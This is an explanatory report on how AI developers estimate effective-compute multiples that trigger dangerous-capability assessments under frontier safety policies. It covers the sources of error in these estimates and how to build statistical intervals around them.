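# Handling uncertainty in effective-compute estimates that trigger dangerous-capability assessments

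## What the effective-compute multiple is and what it decides

Several companies that build large AI models have published safety policies under which they test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help an untrained person make a biological weapon or to do AI research without human direction. A thorough test can take specialists about a month. Companies improve their models continually, so a policy must specify which new versions to test thoroughly. Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each did this partly by using a quantity called effective compute. Anthropic's rule requires a full assessment when a new model has at least four times the effective compute of the last model that was fully assessed.

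Developers have to estimate effective compute from test scores because the records of a training run don't include it. The estimate can fall below a trigger when the true value is above it, or the reverse.

### Effective compute and the baseline curve

"Compute" is the amount of calculation used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Among models that share a training recipe, meaning the same architecture, data mix and training method, performance rises with compute in a fairly regular way. A developer who never changed the recipe could therefore use raw compute to gauge how far a new model has advanced beyond an old one. But developers often change the recipe, and better data or a better architecture can produce a much stronger model from the same amount of calculation. A rule that counted only operations would miss that gain.

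A model's effective compute is the training compute that a baseline recipe would need to match the model's performance. To find it, a developer fixes one baseline recipe, uses it to train a series of models with increasing amounts of compute, gives them all the same tests, and fits a curve to the results. The developer then gives the new model the same tests and finds the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score. That amount is the new model's effective compute, however much compute its own training used.

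Anthropic (2023), in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, defined effective compute as roughly the compute that a model would have taken "if no improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques are included". Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text, and fine-tuning is the shorter phase that shapes it for use. As an example of a performance measure, Anthropic gave cross-entropy loss on a test set, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text it has not seen.

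Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines effective compute differently. In a footnote, it defines an increase of K in effective compute as an improvement in a pretrained model's performance on relevant tasks equal to the improvement from scaling the baseline model's training compute by K. Anthropic planned to track this on a weighted collection of datasets close to the dangers of concern, such as coding and science. The new definition no longer counts fine-tuning, and it replaces general text prediction with tests chosen for their relevance to risk. The choice of tests matters because a model can improve a great deal at chemistry and very little at predicting newspaper prose, in which case its effective compute is higher when measured on chemistry. A model's effective compute is therefore defined only relative to a recipe and a set of tests.

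### The multiple, with one example

Let f(C) be the performance of the baseline recipe at compute C, and let P be the new model's performance on the same tests. The new model's effective compute is the value E at which

f(E) = P.

If E₀ is the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, found in the same way, the multiple is

M = E / E₀.

Suppose the baseline recipe scores 50 points at 10²⁵ operations and gains 20 points with every tenfold increase in compute, so that f(C) = 50 + 20 log₁₀(C / 10²⁵). The last fully assessed model used this recipe and 10²⁵ operations, so it scored 50 and E₀ = 10²⁵. The new model used 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations and a better recipe, and it scores 59.54. Setting f(E) equal to 59.54 gives log₁₀(E / 10²⁵) = 9.54 / 20 = 0.477, so E = 3.0 × 10²⁵ and M = 3.0. Raw compute rose by a factor of 1.5, and the better recipe supplied the remaining factor of 2. If the trigger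 is 4x, no full assessment is due.

When the curve is a straight line, as it is here, the multiple depends only on the slope and the difference between the two scores: M = 10^((P − P₀)/20), where P is the new model's score and P₀ is the old model's. A 2x multiple corresponds to a gain of 6.0 points, 4x to 12.0 points and 6x to 15.6 points. The new model in the example is 2.5 points short of the trigger.

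The arithmetic is similar when loss is used instead of a score. Baseline curves for loss commonly have the form L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below and A and α are fitted constants. The multiple is the ratio of the old model's loss above the floor to the new model's, raised to the power 1/α. If α is 0.05, that power is 20, so the new model has a multiple of 3x if its loss above the floor is 5.3% lower than the old model's, and 4x if it is 6.7% lower.

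The denominator is the last model that the developer *fully assessed*, which need not be the last one it released, so the multiple resets to 1 after each full assessment. For example, a developer might release three models after a full assessment, the first with 2 times the effective compute of the assessed model, the second with 1.5 times that of the first, and the third with 1.4 times that of the second. Relative to the assessed model, their multiples are 2.0x, 3.0x and 4.2x, so the third passes the fourfold trigger even though no single step exceeded 2x. If the developer instead measured each model against its immediate predecessor, it could make a long series of modest releases without a full assessment.

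### A cheap measurement in front of a costly one

In version 2.2, Anthropic divided the work into two stages, a preliminary assessment and a comprehensive one. The preliminary assessment was meant only to determine whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment. It used automated tests, which a company can run often and at little cost. If the model was not notably more capable, no further testing was necessary.

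If the model met the standard, the second stage began. For each level of dangerous capability named in the policy, staff had to map out who might misuse the model and how, and run tests that gave strong evidence that it lacked the relevant skills. They also had to make a serious attempt to draw those skills out, using versions of the model without the safety training that might hide them, and forecast how much the results would improve with further training and better prompting before the next round. Ideally, Anthropic would finish this work and reach a decision within about a month of the trigger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, received a written report and decided together whether the model was far enough below the danger levels to stay under its existing safeguards.

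The developer uses the multiple only to decide whether to examine a model closely, so a multiple above the trigger is not a finding of danger. A model at 10x might be harmless in every respect that the policy covered, and a model at 2x might have picked up an alarming skill that the automated tests did not sample. An error in the multiple can be harder to challenge than one in the full assessment, because a low estimate can keep a model from being fully assessed and leave no report for others to read and dispute.

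The same policy used the multiple in two smaller ways. If a model needed stricter security than Anthropic had in place, the company committed not to train another of "comparable or greater capabilities", which a footnote defined as 1x or more in effective compute. When a full assessment found a model only just below a danger level, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

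The division into stages was less sharp in version 1.0. There Anthropic used 4x as the spacing between evaluations, both within a training run and between finished models. It considered some gap unavoidable because models come in discrete sizes, evaluating one in the middle of training takes effort, and serious tests are slow, since they probably require fine-tuning. A model could overshoot a danger level between tests, so Anthropic kept the spacing smaller than the 6x safety buffer it meant to build into the tests. It added that higher levels of risk might call for closer spacing, such as every 2x.

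### The triggers, 2023 to 2026

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, committed the company to evaluate its models after every 4x increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in areas such as fine-tuning and the tools a model can use. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI committed to run evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

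Three companies chose 2x, 4x and 6x for much the same purpose. A model at 3.0x on the example curve above would have been due for evaluation at OpenAI but not at the other two.

Anthropic kept the 4x figure when it revised its policy in October 2024 (version 2.0) but lengthened the other interval from three months to six. Its stated reason was that the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones and of better methods. On the page where it logs changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) also records that its latest round before the revision had finished three days late, and that the delay had allowed better work. Version 2.2, in force from 14 May 2025, has the trigger in its most developed form. A model counted as notably more capable if it met at least one of two conditions:

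- it performed notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, which the policy defined as 4x or more in effective compute;
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's capabilities had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full assessment at their discretion. Anthropic measured the second condition in calendar time because, it said, it had no metric that would estimate the effect of such improvements more precisely. It was little more confident about the first condition, which relies on effective compute. In the footnote that defines effective compute, Anthropic called the choice of method "an open research question" and said it might replace the concept with a similar metric.

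Anthropic eventually dropped the number and did not replace it with another metric. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, a complete rewrite, on 24 February 2026, and version 3.4 followed on 8 July. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits Anthropic to reporting on the risks of its models every three to six months, whatever their effective compute. Between reports, the company will publish an analysis of a single model if it releases one that it determines to be "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For models in internal use, it has 30 days to publish once it determines that a model could pose risks, from misalignment or from automated research, that significantly exceed those of the models already analysed. The policy gives no number for "significantly" in either case. The determination also now triggers a publication instead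 of a round of testing.

The other two companies moved in the same direction. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in February 2025, refers to regular evaluations and to models that show an exceptional increase in capabilities over earlier ones. OpenAI's April 2025 revision ties the company's duties to deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a danger level.

The measurement problem remains even though the numbers are gone. Somebody at Anthropic still has to judge how much more capable a new model is, presumably from test scores that are as noisy as before, but outsiders now have no stated value to check that judgement against. The older rules also still matter. GovAI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks of this kind have served as a foundation for regulation, citing California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A regulator who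 wants a trigger that others can verify may well return to a multiple.

Version 3.4 still uses a measure close to effective compute in its definition of the danger level for automated research. Anthropic will treat that level as reached if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a baseline year, a ninefold "effective scaleup"; at double the rate, one year would bring an 81-fold scaleup. These figures also show how the two halves of the old trigger would have worked together. At ninefold a year, a developer whose newest model keeps up with the trend reaches 4x after about seven and a half months, so the six-month clock runs out first. At 81-fold a year, it reaches 4x in under four months, and the timing of the assessment then depends on estimating the multiple correctly.

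That faster case is no longer remote. In a filing with the US securities regulator on 10 November 2026, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated that it had determined the level for automated research to be met. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Competent people with extensive access to the same data can evidently disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

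The policy may change again. UA.News, in *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic was considering an update meant to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models. The newest measure is a waiting period. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* that on 30 November 2026 chief executive Dario Amodei said the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. In the same post he recommended 60 to 90 days. A waiting period has a clear advantage over a multiple because nobody has to estimate it, but its length stays the same whether the new model is slightly or vastly better than the old one.

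### What the policies provided for measurement error

Anthropic set the 4x interval in the evaluation protocol of version 1.0 but included no rule for measurement error, and no instruction for what staff should do if they cannot tell whether a model has reached 4x. The word "roughly" in the definition is the only acknowledgement that the quantity is inexact. The safety buffer was meant to cover capabilities that might grow between evaluations, not measurement error.

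The capability assessment chapter in version 2.2 has no rule about error in the estimate either. Anthropic set no confidence level, asked for no interval around the estimate, and did not say whether "4x or more" refers to the best estimate or the highest value the data allow. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind triggers, at 2x and 6x, were also multiples with no rule about error. Version 3.4 has no multiple, so no such rule could apply.

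Version 2.2 allowed the officer to order a full assessment in a close case, and a sensible officer might well have done so, but the policy did not require it. An officer who let a model at 3.9x through without further testing would have complied in full. Oddly, the same document treated doubt differently once a full assessment was under way. Anthropic then had to show that the model was sufficiently far below the danger level, and if it could not, it would act as though the model had exceeded that level. Doubt about the multiple, which determined whether the question of danger came up at all, did not count for or against the model.

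Suppose the 3.0x in the worked example is an estimate with a standard error of 0.30 in the natural logarithm of the multiple. The standard error measures how widely repeated estimates would scatter. The 4x trigger is 0.29 above the estimate on that scale, slightly less than one standard error away. If version 2.2 is read literally and the best estimate is used as the multiple, the model is below the standard and needs no further testing.

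## Where the error in the multiple comes from

An estimate of 3.0x can contain random error, systematic error or both. Random error changes each time the developer repeats the measurement with fresh questions or fresh training runs, and averaging more repetitions reduces it. Systematic error shifts every repetition in the same direction, so averaging does not reduce it.

In the running example, the standard error is 0.30 in the natural logarithm of the multiple, or a factor of 1.35 up or down. If all of that error is random, repeating the whole measurement four times independently and averaging the results would halve it to 0.15. But if the method also has a fault that makes a true 4x model come out as 3x on average, even four hundred repetitions would not correct the fault and would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

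### Noise in the new model's scores

Developers test models on a finite number of questions, and another draw of questions would give a slightly different score. On the example curve, one point of score changes the multiple by 12%, since 10^(1/20) = 1.12. A standard error of 0.30 therefore corresponds to 2.6 points in the difference between the new model's score and the old one's. If the scores are percentages of correct answers, two models scoring near 50% and 60% would show about that much noise when each answers a separate draw of 720 questions. Giving both models the same questions reduces the noise, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference. The multiple is more sensitive to errors in loss. With the exponent of 0.05 used earlier, a 1% error in one model's loss above the floor becomes an error of about 22% in the multiple.

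Longer tests reduce this noise but not the error from differences in how the developer runs them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the software around the model and how much computation the model may use while answering. Such differences add random error if they vary haphazardly and systematic error if they drift in one direction, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) note in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a study of more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They examined one such drift, the increase in context length, which is the amount of preceding text a model can use to predict the next word. By their rough calculation, the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts may have been 10 to 60% of the reduction from algorithmic progress. If a laboratory tests its new model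 with a longer context than it gave the old one, the multiple will be higher, and repeating the test will not remove this error.

Ho and colleagues (2025) also simulated how noise affects the detection of a sudden jump in progress. They generated artificial scores in which capabilities began to grow twice as fast, then checked how soon a fitted trend revealed the change. With moderate noise, it took two to three months. Raising the noise eightfold made detection take about four times as long on average, whereas the size of the jump hardly mattered. When they simulated no jump, their method reported one 38% of the time. Detecting a change in trend is harder than comparing two models, but a developer with noisy scores can likewise miss a real advance or respond to one that never happened.

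### Too few baseline runs

To convert a score gain into compute, the developer divides it by the slope of the baseline curve, so an error in the slope becomes an error in the exponent of the multiple. The example curve gains 20 points per tenfold increase in compute. If the true slope were 15.8 points, the same gain of 9.54 points would mean a multiple of 4.0x instead of 3.0x. Slopes are hard to estimate precisely because each point on the curve requires a training run, and the large runs, which matter most, are expensive and produce models that nobody intends to use.

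Ho and colleagues (2025) had very few data points for estimating how fast capability rises with compute when the recipe stays fixed. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard public tests) into one capability score per model, but only three families of models had enough data for this estimate: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The slopes were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12 capability units per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, and the researchers could not explain why LLaMA 3.1's was so much lower.

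Suppose a laboratory measures a gain in this capability score that corresponds to a 3.0x increase in effective compute at the average slope of 0.168. The same gain is 2.5x at LLaMA 2's slope and 4.7x at LLaMA 3.1's. The choice of four baseline runs would then determine whether the model gets a full assessment.

More runs help, but the multiple also depends on how the developer analyses them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained many small transformers (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) with a modern recipe and with one that undid four improvements made since 2017, including changes to how the network encodes word order and to its learning-rate schedule. The modern recipe was 1.33 times as efficient when they compared curves fitted to each whole series, but 2.7 times as efficient when they compared individual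 training curves. The natural logarithms of these two estimates differ by 0.71, more than twice the standard error in the running example.

A developer might try to avoid baseline runs by measuring each improvement separately and multiplying the gains. Gundlach and colleagues also tried this and got 3.55x for the four improvements. They suspect that an old component performs worse among new ones than it did in its original system, which exaggerates the value of each replacement. A developer using a multiple calculated this way would tend to assess models too often.

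### Extrapolation beyond the largest baseline run

The new model in the running example has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ operations but used half that in training. To check the figure directly, the developer would have to train a baseline model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at twice the cost of the new model. Few developers would pay for that, so most extend the curve beyond its last point.

On a straight line, the multiple depends only on the slope, so the distance does no harm. The multiple will be wrong if the slope changes. If the baseline recipe gained 20 points per tenfold increase up to 10²⁵ operations but only 15 beyond, a score of 59.54 would mean 4.3x, but the developer would still read off 3.0x. Tests with a maximum score are prone to this error because scores flatten as they approach it.

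Ho and colleagues (2024) found that data from a limited range can be consistent with several curves. They compared their own fitted relation between compute and loss with the Kaplan (2020) and Chinchilla (2022) scaling laws. The three had similar slopes between roughly 10¹⁹ and 10²² operations, where most of the study's models lay, but diverged strongly outside that range.

An error in slope can change the multiple greatly when the curves are extrapolated far. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with 1.6 to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and extrapolated their curves to about 100,000 times more compute, the level used for notable models in 2023. They estimated a total gain of 3,360x over the recipes of 2012. Most of that gain depends on the difference in slope between transformers and LSTMs, the networks that preceded them. When they changed that difference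 by 25% in either direction, holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. A company comparing two successive models should need to extrapolate far less, provided it has at least one baseline run near the scale of the older model.

### The choice and weighting of tests

Converting a model's gains on different tests into compute can widen the differences between them. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) collected published results on techniques that improve a model after pretraining. They estimated how much more training compute would have given the same improvement, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. Where they had enough data, they calculated it from a curve fitted to the unimproved models, much as a developer calculates the multiple.

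One of their cases was Minerva, which Google made by fine-tuning its PaLM model on scientific text with its mathematical notation preserved. The gain was about 5x on tests of school mathematics and general science, 67x on university course problems, and 1,700x on competition mathematics. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these figures implausibly high and warned that benchmark scores often plateau or fall as compute rises. If the baseline barely improves with scale on a hard test, a modest rise in score corresponds to a huge amount of compute.

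They also estimated the gain from prompting a model to reason step by step. On seven tests it was between 1.2x and 2x. On an eighth, a set of algebra problems, it was 0.05x, because the larger of the two baseline models had scored lower than the smaller one. They called that figure meaningless. (What to do about a model that no curve can place is a question for a later section.)

Averaging over many tests softens such extremes, but the result then depends on how the tests are weighted. Suppose a new model has a multiple of 2x on coding tests and 6x on biology tests, and both curves are equally steep. Equal weights give 3.5x. Putting three-quarters of the weight on biology gives 4.6x, so the model needs a full assessment, yet neither weighting is a mistake. Ho and colleagues (2025) note that weights can also change unnoticed. For example, splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty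 doubles its influence on their capability score, even though the questions are the same. In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability score predicted, and worse on a benchmark involving images.

The level of performance chosen as the target matters as well as the subject. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, discusses an earlier estimate of progress in image recognition and explains that an easy target makes better algorithms look unimportant, since older methods can reach it with a little more compute. With a hard target, older methods might need an arbitrarily large amount. Ho and colleagues (2024) saw a similar effect in language models. The compute needed to match an older system halved every 5.9 months when they used GPT-2 as the standard and every 14.9 months when they used Megatron-LM.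 So different sets of reasonable tests can give a developer different multiples, even if nobody picks the tests with the result in mind.

### Gains that depend on scale

Some recipe improvements help a large model more than a small one, whereas a better recipe has so far counted as a fixed factor, such as the 2x in the running example. The clearest case is the change from the Kaplan to the Chinchilla scaling law. Both are rules for dividing a compute budget between a bigger network and more training data, and much more goes to data under the Chinchilla law. Ho and colleagues (2024) calculated the loss that the Kaplan division would reach at a given budget, then the compute that the Chinchilla division would need to reach the same loss. The saving was 1.75x for a model the size of GPT-2 and 4x for one the size of PaLM.

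Whether this single innovation reaches a 4x trigger depends on the scale at which a company adopts it. A company that adopted it at GPT-2's scale, and changed nothing else, would have been far below the trigger, but at PaLM's scale it would have reached the trigger and probably passed it. The 4x gain is the compute saved by using the new recipe to match an old model, whereas under Anthropic's definition a developer works out how far the *old* recipe must scale up to match the new model. Davidson and colleagues point out that these two calculations give different answers when the gain depends on scale. Here the second gives the larger answer, because the new recipe's advantage grows with scale.

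The size of the saving is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues derived their own formula for the change and got 3.7x at 1.3 × 10²² operations, but PaLM used nearly 200 times as much compute.

Their main experiment tested the older change from LSTMs to transformers. They defined the gain as a function f(C), such that a model trained with the new recipe and compute C/f(C) performs as well as one trained with the old recipe and compute C. A fixed multiple is the case where f(C) is constant. They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute. The transformer's advantage was 7.9x at an easy target for the loss and 29x at a harder one. The curves for the modern and older transformer recipes had almost the same slope, so the gain between them stayed roughly constant. The gain from most recent improvements may therefore depend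 little on compute. But the experiments used tiny models and left out several important innovations, including the use of many specialised sub-networks in one model, which they covered only with estimates from other papers.

A scale-dependent gain also makes the multiple depend on the age of the baseline recipe. If two transformers share the modern recipe and the second is trained with three times the compute of the first, the multiple is 3.0x on a modern baseline curve. Gundlach and colleagues found that loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.093) for the modern transformer and as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. An LSTM would therefore need 3^(0.093/0.067) = 4.6 times as much compute to make the same improvement, so the multiple is 4.6x on an LSTM baseline curve. It is about 3.15x on a baseline curve for the older transformer, whose exponent was 0.089. Nobody would use an LSTM as a baseline today,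 but a company that keeps one baseline recipe for years to keep its figures comparable faces a similar risk whenever the field finds something that changes the exponent.

### Post-training and inference-time computation

Anthropic's version 2.2 counts only the pretrained model's performance, but much of a finished system's capability comes later, from fine-tuning, from tools such as a web browser, and from letting the model compute for longer before it answers (inference-time computation). Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would have. The fine-tuning these techniques needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

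In one experiment from the survey, OpenAI researchers had a language model write 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and trained a second copy to pick the best. This let a model with 6 billion parameters outperform one with 175 billion, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The extra training used about 0.05% as much compute as the original training, but answering each question took about 200 times as much compute as before.

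Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, have made the omission larger. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch from conventional to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but they leave this gain out of their totals. A developer who measures only pretrained models leaves it out too. If both models benefit equally from later training, the omission cancels in the ratio. Usually, though, the methods have improved between the two models, so the multiple comes out too low. Anthropic's six-month clock was meant to catch such improvements, but several can occur within six months.

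Testing the finished system instead would include these gains in the multiple, but the developer would have to decide how much computation to allow per question, since a larger allowance raises the score. The gains also vary by task. Fine-tuning and human feedback made OpenAI's InstructGPT much better at following instructions, but Davidson and colleagues found no gain on many standard language tests.

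### Why published rates of progress disagree

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve across the industry differ by far more than a factor of 1.35. The highest recent estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the technical governance team at MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI. The post ranks models from 2023 to 2025 by an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen levels of the index, it tracks over time the smallest amount of training compute with which a model had reached that level.

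| Study | What it measured | Yearly reduction in compute for the same performance | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Sum of known innovations, 2012–2023 | 2.1x | 1.8x to 2.6x if the slope difference changes by 25% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Capability score from 38 benchmarks | 6x | 1x to 50x |
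| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level of an index, 2023–2025 | 16x (median) or 57x (weighted mean) | 2x to 200x (author's forecast for the next year) |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The MIRI figure is for matching performance that someone has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first because a later developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers. It also includes post-training, which Ho and colleagues left out in 2024. Other recent estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists a guess of about 4x a year by Anthropic's chief executive and a separate estimate of about 3x based on falling prices.

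The rest is measurement error, which is large. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports rates for individual levels that range from 2.1x, on a line through two models released five weeks apart, to almost 30,000x. A commenter took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. The author replied that one should not trust the exact figure but that the results still pointed to faster progress than the usual 3x. When the author removed two models that the commenter suspected of distorting the result, the weighted mean fell from 57x to 44x and the median did not change. Epoch AI is similarly cautious about the whole literature. Its *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

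These ranges do not apply to a laboratory comparing two of its own models. The laboratory knows how much compute each model used, whereas outside researchers often have to guess. It can give both models the same questions under the same conditions, so that many faults in the tests cancel. It can train its own baseline series instead of relying on model families released by other companies. It also estimates a single ratio between two models rather than a trend across dozens of models built by rival organisations for different purposes. A standard error of 0.30 is therefore consistent with published yearly rates that differ twentyfold.

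The literature matters if a developer skips the baseline runs and uses a published rate of algorithmic progress instead. Suppose the new model used 1.5 times the compute of the old one and came out six months later. If algorithms improve at 2.7x a year, they contribute a factor of 1.6 and the multiple is 2.5x. At 16x a year, they contribute a factor of 4 and the multiple is 6x. A regulator with access only to public information would be in much the same position.

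### What a statistical interval can capture

Noise in the scores is the easiest error to capture, because the developer can repeatedly resample its questions and see how far the estimate moves. An interval can also include the scatter of the baseline runs around the curve, if there are enough runs and the curve has the right shape. The next section gives the calculation.

An interval can capture only part of the uncertainty about tests and about the shape of the curve. A developer can resample whole tests as well as questions, but only from the collection it has already chosen. It can also try several curves. Ho and colleagues (2024) compared about 90 versions of their statistical model. Their preferred version gave a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the time the compute requirement takes to halve. Pooling the ten best versions widened it to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. The wider interval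 reflects more of the uncertainty, but it still covers only versions they thought to try.

Data from the baseline runs cannot show a change of slope beyond the largest of them or a gain that appears only at larger scale, and tests of pretrained models cannot show the effect of post-training. Intervals computed from those data therefore cannot include these errors, however carefully the developer computes them. The transformer and LSTM curves of Gundlach and colleagues fitted their data very closely, with 95% intervals of at most 0.001 either side of the exponents. The 25% change that moved their total from 3,360x to 485x or 35,860x was only 0.0065, but this is more than six times the margin of those intervals. The researchers expected the main uncertainty to come from the tuning of the training runs, the assumed floor and the dataset.

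If the 0.30 in the running example covers only noisy scores and scattered baseline runs, the interval around 3.0x doesn't account for overlooked gains. An overlooked gain of one third would make the true multiple 4x without widening that interval.

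## Confidence intervals for the multiple

The curve gives a baseline model's expected performance for a given amount of training compute. To estimate a multiple, a developer uses it in reverse, to find the compute that the baseline recipe would have needed to reach a measured performance. Statisticians call this inverse prediction, or calibration. Chemists routinely do the same when they measure an instrument's response to samples of known concentration, fit a line, and use the line to find the concentration of a new sample.

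*A Dynamic Approach to Linear Statistical Calibration* (2014) credits the standard solution to Eisenhart in 1939. If the fitted line is y = b₀ + b₁x and the new sample gives a response y₀, the estimate is x₀ = (y₀ − b₀)/b₁. In 1967 Krutchkoff proposed regressing x on y instead, which avoids inverting the line. His method multiplies each estimate's distance from the average x of the calibration samples by the squared correlation. Baseline runs usually lie so close to their curve that the choice of method hardly matters. At a squared correlation of 0.99, the 3.0x of the running example would become 2.97x.

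AI developers already use Eisenhart's approach to judge changes to a training recipe. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a baseline curve to find the compute that corresponds to a new recipe's loss, then dividing it by the compute the new recipe used. That ratio would be 2.0 in the running example, because it leaves out the rise in raw compute. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) instead fits a curve to each of two architectures and inverts both, and finds at one point that the first needs 2.2 times the compute of the second. The second curve adds its own fitting errors. One curve is enough for a trigger, because the developer has the new model and can measure its loss.

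### How the inversion magnifies error

Call a model's loss above the floor its reducible loss, and write R₀ for the old model's and R₁ for the new model's. The multiple is (R₀/R₁)^(1/α), where α is the exponent of the baseline curve, so its natural logarithm is

ln M = D/α, where D = ln R₀ − ln R₁.

An error in D therefore becomes an error 1/α times as large in ln M. With α = 0.05, that factor is 20. Doubling compute then lowers the reducible loss by 3.4%, so a developer who misjudges that loss by 3.4% misjudges effective compute by a factor of two. A steeper curve makes 1/α smaller. It would be 11 with the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues found for small modern transformers.

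The floor is also uncertain because the developer can't observe it and has to infer it from the way the curve flattens. *LeRoPE* (2026), a study of how transformers encode word positions, fitted a curve with three constants to five baseline points and warns that this leaves the floor only weakly determined. For example, if the old model's loss is 2.0000 and the new one's is 1.9893, a floor of 1.80 and an exponent α of 0.05 give a multiple of 3.0x. Lowering the floor to 1.70 without changing α gives 2.1x. But the developer also has to refit α, which must fall to 0.033 to keep the same slope at the old model, and this brings the multiple back to 3.0x. Errors in the floor and the exponent largely cancel near the data, so an interval that treats them as independent can be much too wide.

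Some researchers avoid the floor by joining the baseline points with straight lines. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) extends the line past the last point with the slope of the nearest segment. Loss curves are convex, so between two points the straight line lies above the true curve and the multiple comes out too high, as *LeRoPE* points out. Past the last point, the line falls below the curve and the multiple comes out too low. Suppose the two largest baseline runs used 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations and the new model's true multiple is 3.0x. Extending a straight line through those runs gives 1.4x if the horizontal axis is compute, and 2.7x if it is the logarithm of compute. New models usually lie past the last baseline run, so this method makes missed assessments more likely.

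### The running example, step by step

The new model's reducible loss is 5.345% below the old model's, so D = 0.0549. Dividing D by 0.05 gives ln M = 1.099, so M = 3.0.

Now suppose that random errors of all kinds add up to a standard error of 1.5% in the ratio of the two losses, or 0.015 in D. Dividing by 0.05 again gives a standard error of 0.30 in ln M. If the errors are roughly normal, the two-sided 95% interval for ln M is

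1.099 ± 1.96 × 0.30, or 0.511 to 1.687.

Exponentiating this interval gives 1.7x to 5.4x. For the one-sided 95% upper bound, the developer adds 1.645 standard errors to the log estimate instead of adding and subtracting 1.96, which gives 1.099 + 0.494 = 1.592, or 4.9x.

The same comparison can be made directly in loss, without inverting the scaling law. The 4x trigger corresponds to a reducible loss 6.7% below the old model's. The measured drop is 5.3%. The shortfall of 1.4 percentage points is smaller than the standard error, so the measurement does not rule out that the model is at the trigger.

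The calculation uses logarithms because the noise is in the loss, and ln M is proportional to D whereas M is not. Adding one standard error raises the estimate from 3.0x to 4.05x, while subtracting one lowers it only to 2.2x. A symmetric interval around the multiple itself ignores this difference. With a standard error of 0.9, the two-sided 95% interval would be 1.2x to 4.8x, with both ends too low, and the one-sided 95% upper bound would be 4.5x instead of 4.9x. If the standard error in the logarithm were 0.60, the symmetric interval would start below zero, although a multiple cannot be negative.

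If the developer repeated the whole measurement many times and built a 95% confidence interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true multiple. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular model's multiple is between 1.7x and 5.4x. To give a probability for that, the developer has to specify which values were plausible before the measurement, as in a Bayesian method.

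### Error propagation and Fieller's theorem

So far the exponent has counted as exact. In practice it comes from a handful of training runs, and its error belongs in the interval. The usual approach is error propagation, which works out how much the result shifts when each fitted constant shifts a little, and combines the shifts according to the variances and covariances of the constants. For ln M = D/α it gives

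variance of ln M ≈ (s_D² + (ln M)²·s_α² − 2·ln M·s_Dα)/α²,

where s_D and s_α are the standard errors of D and α, and s_Dα is their covariance.

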